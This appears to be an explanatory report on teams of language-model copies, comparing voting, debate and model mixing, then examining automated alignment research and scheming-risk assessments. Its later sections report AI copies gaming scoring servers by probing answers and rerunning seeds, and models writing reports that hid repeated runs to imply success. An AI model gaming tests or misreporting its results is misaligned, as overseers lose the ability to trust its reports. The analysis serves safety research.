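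Trying the same approach many times can help, since the three-hundredth attempt may succeed where the others failed. But if the approach can't work, every copy will fail. Suppose a problem has two possible approaches. One gives each copy an independent 5% chance of success and the other never works, but nobody knows which is which. If 100 copies all pick the same approach, the chance of solving the problem is about 50%. If 50 copies try each approach, the chance rises to about 92%.

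Many open problems have far more than two possible approaches, so the number of different ideas that copies can produce matters. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic and removed those that were too similar to an earlier one. About 200 (5%) remained. New ideas became rarer as the list grew, so doubling the number of attempts would have produced far fewer than another 200.

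The exact count depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates. Si and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 on a scale of similarity in meaning, but a researcher might find useful differences between two ideas that a program treats as the same. No one asked people for 4,000 ideas on one topic, and they would surely have repeated themselves too. Experts rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers, so a model can apparently produce a good idea and then repeat it many times.

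*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did, even after the researchers accounted for the way the models structured their answers. The studies of the "artificial hivemind", in which models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests, lacked this human comparison. Copies of one model would presumably give answers at least as similar as those of different models, though short creativity tests are very different from research.

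In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better in machine-learning competitions when they consider a wider range of ideas. These competitions score each solution on hidden data. Agents that considered a wider range of approaches tended to score better. Stronger models might simply have more ideas, so the researchers also changed how varied the agents' ideas were while keeping the model the same. More variety still led to better results. Such competitions suit variety unusually well, because an agent can try several approaches and keep the one with the best score.

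## What discussion, varied prompts and mixed models change

When no checker can pick out the right answer, shared errors limit the benefit of adding copies. An operator can try to overcome this limit by letting the copies discuss their answers, giving them different instructions or documents, or including other models in the team.

### Debate among copies

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The hope is that agents will notice their mistakes when they read better arguments.

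Because a debate ends with a vote, a debating group could beat a single agent even if the discussion didn't help. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and discussion by also counting the votes before the agents read each other's answers. Each group had five copies of a small open model. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic.

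| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

In the worst-performing form of discussion, a central agent collected the others' answers and wrote the new answer each round. Even the best form did worse than a plain vote, although it used more computation. Five agents that answer once and revise twice write 15 answers, so a vote among 15 answers would have been a fairer comparison.

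Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model, in which an agent treats each teammate's answer as another piece of evidence. Suppose five copies each have a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers are right, so reading them leaves a copy's chance of being right at 60%. The copies move towards the truth if four answers are right and away from it if only two are, but these changes cancel out. This makes a copy's chance of being right a martingale, which is a quantity whose expected value stays the same.

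A vote by the five copies before any discussion would be right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, the group is right only 60% of the time, because it has one opinion instead of five. Discussion can therefore remove the independence that makes a vote worthwhile.

Discussion sometimes makes a group less accurate than a single agent. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote of five was right 99% of the time. After five rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answer, the group was right only 67% of the time. Neutral drift would have lowered its accuracy to about 81%, so the discussion probably did additional harm.

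The martingale model leaves out the content of the arguments. If agents can tell a sound argument from a bad one, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones. To see how much this could help, Choi and colleagues kept each correct answer unchanged once an agent gave it, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the answers, so it shows what a debate could achieve with a perfect checker. When the agents instead gave extra weight to the majority's answer, they reached about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

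These were small models answering short questions. A model with 32 billion weights gave a similar result on school mathematics, where voting and the best debates both scored 94%. Stronger models may be better at judging arguments, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem did correct some of each other's mistakes. But agreement after a discussion is poor evidence that mistakes have been corrected. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi estimates, copies agreed much more after a debate but were hardly more accurate.

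### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion helps a group more when its members know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know separately.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example. Seven facts favour option A and four equally strong facts favour option B. Three people each know all four facts for B but only three for A, one that they all know and two that nobody else knows. Each therefore prefers B, although together they have the evidence to choose A.

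In one experiment, groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the facts were divided among the students in a way that made another candidate look better, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion.

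Stasser and Titus suggest two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that more people know is more likely to come up. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. A 2012 review of such studies, cited in *Consilience*, found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones.

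Groups of language models make the same mistake. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks, some adapted from studies of people. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), across 15 models, groups often had all the facts they needed and still agreed on a wrong answer. Neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted how well its groups did.

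Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts was also a hidden-profile task. Each model's groups of four made 400 decisions, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17% to 36%. If four agents tossed coins, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time, so the weaker groups' results ranged from worse than chance to slightly better. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, which suggests that the agents could weigh the evidence but failed to share it or act on it. Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence. The Mythos 5 result supports this, but the model's lead over all the others looks more like a jump than a steady trend.

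Agents can't solve the problem just by trusting a lone dissenter more. Believing every surprising report would help them on a hidden profile but hurt them when a source sometimes lies. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

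An operator can put all the copies' documents into one agent's context, a remedy that a committee of people lacks. If the documents don't fit, it may help to have each copy list its facts before any copy states a preference.

### Agreement without a reason

Language models can also reach agreement when there is nothing to discuss. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the others' current choices and asked it to choose again, without ever telling the agents to agree.

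Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that a split of 60 to 40 gives m = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the majority's option was close to

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. With a split of 60 to 40, P is about 55% if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. At 1, the majority attracts agents only in proportion to its present size. Above 1, a small lead tends to grow. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

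Groups of Llama 3 70B agents could reach full agreement with up to about 30 agents, and groups of GPT-4o agents with up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was about 1,000, although De Marzo and colleagues ran the full simulation only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest number they tried.

For most of these models, β fell as the group grew. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to perception, because the models recognised a large majority in a group of any size but often missed a narrow one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could count long lists about as well as short ones, so the cause remains unclear. Newer models may not have this limit. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority force of three models, including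 GPT-5 mini, stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500. The models' own preferences between the options tended to matter less in larger groups.

The agents in the first experiment saw no arguments and had no right answer to find, so the experiment doesn't show that they would follow a majority against good evidence. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says it reveals a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. But it does show that 1,000 agents may all agree because one opinion gained a small lead by chance. An operator can better judge how strong the evidence is by recording the agents' answers before they see each other's.

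### Different words, same mistakes

The simplest way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature, but this hardly affected the accuracy of the Fermi estimates. Another way is to give each copy a different role. A copy that answers as a lawyer will sound different from one that answers as a programmer, but both may misread the same graph.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured differences between answers with a number they call K*, the effective number of channels. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares every pair. If all the answers mean the same, K* is 1. If n answers are completely unrelated, K* is n. For two answers with a similarity of s, the formula is

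K* = 2^H, where H = −a log₂ a − b log₂ b, a = (1 + s)/2 and b = (1 − s)/2.

A similarity of 0.9 gives a K* of 1.22. Unlike the effective number based on correlated errors, K* requires no answer key, but it measures differences in what agents write rather than in what they get wrong. The table shows how much the two measures can differ for majority votes on ARC, a test of school science.

| Group | K* | Accuracy |
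|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different roles | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models, different roles | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Assigning roles increased K*, the number of effective channels, about three times as much as using different models did, but it hardly changed accuracy. Using different models made the answers only slightly more varied, yet improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that K* governs performance.

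Variety among correct answers also predicted accuracy better than overall variety did. Some of this is probably automatic, because a group with more correct answers has more texts that can differ from each other.

Roles helped more on a test of formal logic, where they raised the accuracy of votes by four or more Qwen or Llama agents by about 6 to 12 points. But a prompt such as "You are a careful logician" may make every copy more accurate rather than make their mistakes less alike. To tell which, researchers would have to compare a group with varied roles to one in which every copy has the most useful role. Roles may also raise scores by avoiding a fault caused by the standard prompt, such as answers in a form that the grading program can't read. This probably happened with GPT-5 mini, which scored between 0% and 6% with the standard prompt, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option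 questions, and 35% to 55% with roles.

An unsuitable role can also make a copy worse. Choi and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to a team of copies whose roles included lawyer and economist. Its members were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 87% for copies without roles, though the two groups' votes were about equally accurate. On medical questions, giving copies roles such as doctor and psychologist made their vote 3 points more accurate.

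Giving copies different documents and tools is more likely to change their errors than giving them different roles. A copy told to act as an accountant may still get a long multiplication wrong, but a calculator would prevent that error. A document can also correct a factual error that every copy learned in training. Yang and colleagues list tools among the sources of diversity, but their experiments varied only models and roles.

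### Two agents against sixteen

Yang and colleagues claim that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. Over seven tests, a vote of two agents that differed in both model and role was right 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. The figures for debate were almost the same. When only the models differed, it took four agents to match the sixteen.

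The score for identical agents is an average over three small models. An operator choosing between one model and a mixture would use the best of the three, so the average understates how well copies of one model can do.

Errors that cancel out can't easily explain the pair's success either. When two voters disagree, they tie, and if a coin toss settles the tie, the pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average, however different they are. A simple vote between two typical agents could not produce the gain seen on school mathematics, where a single agent was right 50.8% of the time and two different models with the same prompt were right 86.5% of the time. The two members were therefore probably better than the average agent in the comparison, either because of their roles or because the pair left out a weak model.

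The logic test allows a fairer comparison because Yang and colleagues report its results for each model. In a vote, two identical Llama agents scored 45.2% and sixteen scored 42.9%, so a pair could match sixteen without diversity. When all the agents had roles, mixed groups scored between 1.6 points less and 4.0 points more than the best single-model group of the same size. The test has 126 questions, so 4 points equal five questions. Picking the best model after seeing the results gives single-model groups a small advantage, but the benefit of mixing still looks modest.

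Yang and colleagues report that mixed groups beat the best single model by up to 14 points, but they measured this in debate, which lowered the scores of some single-model groups. Eight Qwen agents with different roles scored 50% before their discussion and 38% after it. Mixed groups lost less, which may be a real benefit of diversity, but an operator could avoid most of the loss by skipping the debate.

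### Several answers from the best model

Voting works for short answers, but a group that writes essays or advice needs another way to combine its members' work. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models write answers, then gave those answers to other models to use in writing better ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer, this method scored 65.1% using only open models, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

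Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the models needed to be different. A mixture of six models scored 59.1%, and using six answers from the strongest model instead raised the score to 65.7%. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone and the weakest scored 25.4%, so the mixture had been combining good answers with much worse ones.

To separate the two effects, they tested more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures on general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Results improved with both the average accuracy of the members and the variety of their answers, but a difference of one standard deviation in accuracy mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same difference in variety. These ratios depend on which models they tried. If all the models had been almost equally good, variety would have explained more of the difference in results.

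Li and colleagues tested mixing models where it should help most, by combining the three tests into one with a different model best at each part. The best mixture scored 60.0%, only slightly more than the 59.7% for six answers from the best all-round model. Sending each question to the model best at its subject raised the score to between 62.7% and 63.8%. So if an operator can tell what kind of question it is, choosing the best model for it works better than mixing all three.

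Li and colleagues describe their method as using a single model, but in the main comparison one model wrote the six answers and another combined them, so the team already had some diversity. When the same model did both jobs, the gains were smaller, at 2 to 3 points. In a further test, they combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Adding one of similar accuracy improved the result by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

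### Accuracy against independence

A small calculation shows how much accuracy an operator should give up for independence. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 10, so the variance of its errors is 100, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.9. The average of two copies then has a variance of 95. Now replace the second copy with a different model whose estimates are typically off by s, and whose errors have a correlation of r with the first model's. The average has a variance of

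(100 + s² + 20rs) / 4.

If s is 12 and r is 0.3, the variance is 79, so adding the less accurate model works better than adding a second copy of the first. If s is 15, the variance is 104, and the first model would do better alone.

| Correlation with the first model | Largest typical error worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 |
| 0.3 | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 |

Weighting the estimates makes less accurate models useful. If the model with a typical error of 15 counts for 23% of the average instead of half, the variance falls from 104 to 87. But the operator can find the right weight only from past questions with known answers.

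An ordinary majority vote counts every vote equally. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time votes with two weaker models that are as accurate as each other. Even if all three make independent errors, the vote beats the strong model only if each weaker model is right more than two thirds of the time.

Turkmen and colleagues tested a way of choosing team members that starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers add the most information about the correct answer to what the team's existing answers provide. On yes/no questions about medicine, it chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1 and then models from three other companies. The hidden scores behind the models' errors had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different companies.

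This team of five was wrong 16.3% of the time, while the five most accurate models, most of them from OpenAI, were wrong 17.0% of the time. A method that simply avoided models with similar answers did worse, at about 17.3%. Its second choice was a small Llama model that was right only 66% of the time.

The gain over a single model was also small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 17% of the medical questions. On general knowledge, the best single model was wrong about 15% of the time, a chosen team of six 14.1%, and all thirteen models together 17.1%. The team of thirteen did badly partly because of how Turkmen and colleagues combined the answers. They estimated the meaning of each pattern of answers from about 8,000 questions, but thirteen yes/no answers can form 8,192 patterns, so many patterns were rare or missing.

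### When each remedy pays

When all the copies have the same information about a short question, an operator should start with a vote and hold a discussion only if the copies can check each other's arguments. An agent can point to the faulty step in a proof or a program, but agents discussing a forecast may have nothing to go on except how many others disagree with them.

Giving the copies different documents is worthwhile when there is too much material for one copy to read well. The team then needs a procedure to bring out facts that only one copy has, because free discussion often misses them. Assigning roles is easy to try, but the operator should test them on questions with known answers and compare which questions the copies get wrong, not how different their answers sound. Raising the temperature is probably more useful in a search with a checker, where one unusual success is enough,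 than in a vote.

A second model is worth adding if it is nearly as accurate as the first and often right where the first is wrong. The team also needs a way to choose the second model's answer when it is right. If five copies of the first model make the same mistake and the second model answers correctly, the correct answer loses a vote five to one. The operator can still benefit by treating the lone disagreement as a reason to check the answer, if such disagreements are rare enough to check.

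## Automated alignment research by copies of one model

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some developers hope to hand much of it to AI, so that each generation of models helps make the next one safe. Many copies of a model are well suited to the parts of this work that have a numerical score. Other parts depend on judgement, and a mistake that all the copies share could go unnoticed there.

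### The plan

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow compared with AI models. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith worries that AI labour will speed up the development of more capable models while safety work still depends on people. Carlsmith proposes first building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. This is probably easier than building a safe superintelligence directly, and copies of the AI could then help with the remaining alignment research.

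*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a programme might run. Copies of the current model work with people on ways to make the next model safe. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming (here, pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new model, and its copies join the research on its successor.

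Each assessment relies on the model cleared in the one before. If each of ten assessments independently had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%. After the first mistake, a scheming model would help assess the next model.

### Nine copies and a score

Anthropic tested part of this plan in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this, the researchers had a small, weak model label training examples for a larger, stronger one. The copies had to find a way to train the strong model on these labels, which contained many mistakes, so that it performed better than the weak one.

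The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% when it learns from the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

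Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the invented example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the copies' student 79.4%. Each copy worked in its own computing environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its students' answers to a server that returned a score.

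One of the copies' methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example, then combined the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction. A simpler method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the copies were free to invent new ones. The copies also worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week. They could submit answers to the test questions as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting those particular questions.

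Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the researchers applied the two best methods to new subjects. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied on the strong model's unaided judgments, which were much worse on code.

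The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the copies' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical account it is the one that had scored 0.78. Whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a commercial model is therefore unclear. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions too crudely, by making it choose between A and B without any reasoning.

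### Tricks that raise the score

Some copies found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one copy ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually correct. In programming, where the task was to judge whether code was correct, copies ran the code instead.

Another trick was to extract correct answers from the scoring server. Copies changed one answer at a time and resubmitted, doing this for the five questions they were least sure about. If the score rose, the new answer was right. They also trained many students that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that happened to do best and used it to train the next generation.

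Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that exploited flaws in the test, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. A high score can come from a good method or from a flaw in the test, so a scoring server is a much weaker checker than Lean.

### Different starting points

Each of the nine copies had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine copies without these suggestions. Those copies soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was almost three times the human result, which puts it a little below 0.69.

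To follow the range of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families. They then calculated the entropy of the families the team was working on at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the copies working on family i. Nine copies working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.92, and if all nine work on the same one, it is zero. In the team without suggestions, entropy fell quickly as the copies concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The suggestions largely prevented this.

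This result is some of the most direct evidence that copies working on a research problem make less progress because they think alike, as they also tended to do when choosing programming projects. But there was only one team of each kind. The suggestions may also have helped by pointing at least one copy towards a good method, which would be a benefit of information rather than diversity. Giving all nine copies in a team the single most useful suggestion would help separate the two effects.

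The copies could not easily supply the variety themselves. In smaller trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the work began. Most of the ideas again concerned a few approaches such as self-training, and the teams that used the pool did much worse. Generating more ideas and having Claude debate them reduced the problem without removing it. A rigid workflow also hurt results, because it kept copies from first running a small, quick experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing, as they did when left to themselves. An operator seems to do best by choosing where each copy starts and letting the copy decide the rest.

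### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered more practical problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model.

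The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five public tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This makes it hard to win by exploiting a flaw in a single test.

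Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the behaviour. The figure was lowest for giving in to users and highest for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. All ten behaviours also improved on a test the copies had never seen, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The training lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of 10 points. Some of the models may have become safer partly by becoming less useful.

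For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. A copy cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid people $150.

But the human experts never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. The copies tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best, which favours lucky scores as well as good methods. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. Someone who had seen the results might have revised an idea to raise the one test score that had not improved. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The result shows that copies can cheaply find something better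 than an expert's untested first idea, which is useful even if experts with the same number of attempts would do better.

### When convergence did little harm

The follow-up complicates the lesson about starting points. Copies again converged on one kind of method for each behaviour, but the scores kept rising, and a wider range of ideas was not associated with better results. Of the methods for stopping models from giving in to users, 98% trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in. Of the methods for reducing power-seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer good answers over bad ones.

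Scores rose even as the copies converged, but more varied teams might have improved faster. Chen and colleagues also tested this, comparing 30 new runs given a human researcher's starting idea with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own. The results were similar, and giving five teammates five different human ideas didn't help either.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The April problem had no good published solution, while the copies in August began with a survey of methods already known to work on similar failures. When the obvious approach is a good one, a team loses little if everyone refines it. The April suggestions were also vague, whereas the August ones were complete ideas that a copy had to try first. Specific ideas had been less useful than vague ones in the April trials as well.

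In another experiment, an AI judge rejected any proposal it considered too familiar. Under this constraint, the copies found more original methods that scored at least as well on the tests they were trying to improve on. In separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more original method was much better at preventing power-seeking but worse at preventing models from giving in to users.

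Sharing results may have mattered more than variety. Without the forum where copies posted their findings, a team working on the problem of models giving in to users closed 17.1% of the distance, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs with the same setup can differ by several points.

The researchers also looked for cheating and found confirmed cases in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. None of the 39 produced a method they reported as the best. In 26 of them, a copy had trained or submitted the same thing again, hoping to score higher by luck. However, Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and it is the same model as the copies it was reviewing, so the 2.4% leaves out any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

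In the experiment closest to the full plan, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve this same audit score, which would not have reflected any problem that nobody had thought to include.

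### Inventing a training method

The August copies mostly adapted known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new one. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one.

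Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

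Newer models, whose training data probably covered SDPO, did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models evidently also had difficulty carrying out a good idea, so a wider range of ideas would not have been enough.

Epoch AI's test was harder than Anthropic's. It compared the models with SDPO, a published success chosen in hindsight from everything that human researchers had tried, whereas Anthropic's copies had to beat one week of tuning or one untested idea. A typical human team given the same task and budget would probably also fail to match SDPO. The results cover only one invention, so they are weak evidence about how often models can innovate.

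The misleading reports matter more for teams of copies. Two models from different companies inflated their results in the same way, and this was also the most common form of cheating among Anthropic's copies. Two such reports are therefore not independent confirmation that a method worked.

### Research without a reliable score

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, think the greatest danger comes from research whose results can't be scored well. They argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of the AIs doing it is scheming.

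A task is called crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a proof, and fuzzy if there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to check because human judgement is unreliable. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and it took decades of work to change their minds.

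In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Alignment researchers can't safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted faults, and judge what the results mean for the real model. If that judgement is too optimistic, the developer may find out only after deploying a dangerous system.

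People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because models are trained on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. If training removes everything they catch, the model makes half as many mistakes, 10 obvious and 90 subtle, but the same reviewers would now catch only 18% of them.

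AIs doing alignment research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read it, which would reveal the test. Their later arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. And thousands of copies may write more papers than reviewers can read carefully.

Shared weights make all of this worse, because a second copy is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI researchers' outputs may be more correlated than human researchers', but they offer no measurements. The Fermi estimates suggest that the correlation could be very high, although estimating quantities is a very different task from judging an experiment.

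### Ten reassuring papers

Even if every paper is sound, a developer can make a mistake when combining their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. A developer who treated these papers as independent evidence would be too confident that the model isn't scheming.

Suppose that before any research we consider the model equally likely to be safe or scheming, and give the shared assumption a 90% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each study will give a reassuring result for a safe model and has a 50% chance of giving one for a scheming model. If it is false, all ten studies will give reassuring results whether the model is safe or scheming.

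A safe model always produces ten reassuring results. For a scheming model, the probability is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101.

From even odds, the probability that the model is scheming is therefore 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%.

Suppose the developer treats the papers as independent. Each paper on its own has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 of reassuring people about a scheming model. If the papers were independent, the probability that all ten would do so would be 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, so the developer concludes that the risk is about 0.25%. Although no paper contains an error, the true figure is 36 times as high.

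| Reassuring papers | Actual chance of scheming | Chance if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 5 | 11% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 9.1% | practically 0 |

The two calculations give nearly the same result for two papers, so a developer who tested the method on a small body of evidence would not notice a problem. The gap grows with the number of papers, and a large team of copies increases that number.

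Splitting the work between different assumptions greatly reduces the risk. If five papers rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, the risk after ten reassuring results is 1.6%, compared with 9.2% if all ten papers rely on the same assumption. However, someone has to check that the two assumptions really are different.

The example optimistically treats the assumption as equally likely to hold for safe and scheming models. A scheming model might be able to make the assumption fail, for example by learning to influence its own training. If the assumption had only a 70% chance of holding for a scheming model, the risk after ten reassuring papers would be 23%.

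A developer could try to simplify the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers. But if an AI model chooses them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on each other. These can handle known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not an assumption that nobody has noticed. A more practical suggestion is to hide errors in a collection of research and measure how many the reviewers find.

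### Are people any better?

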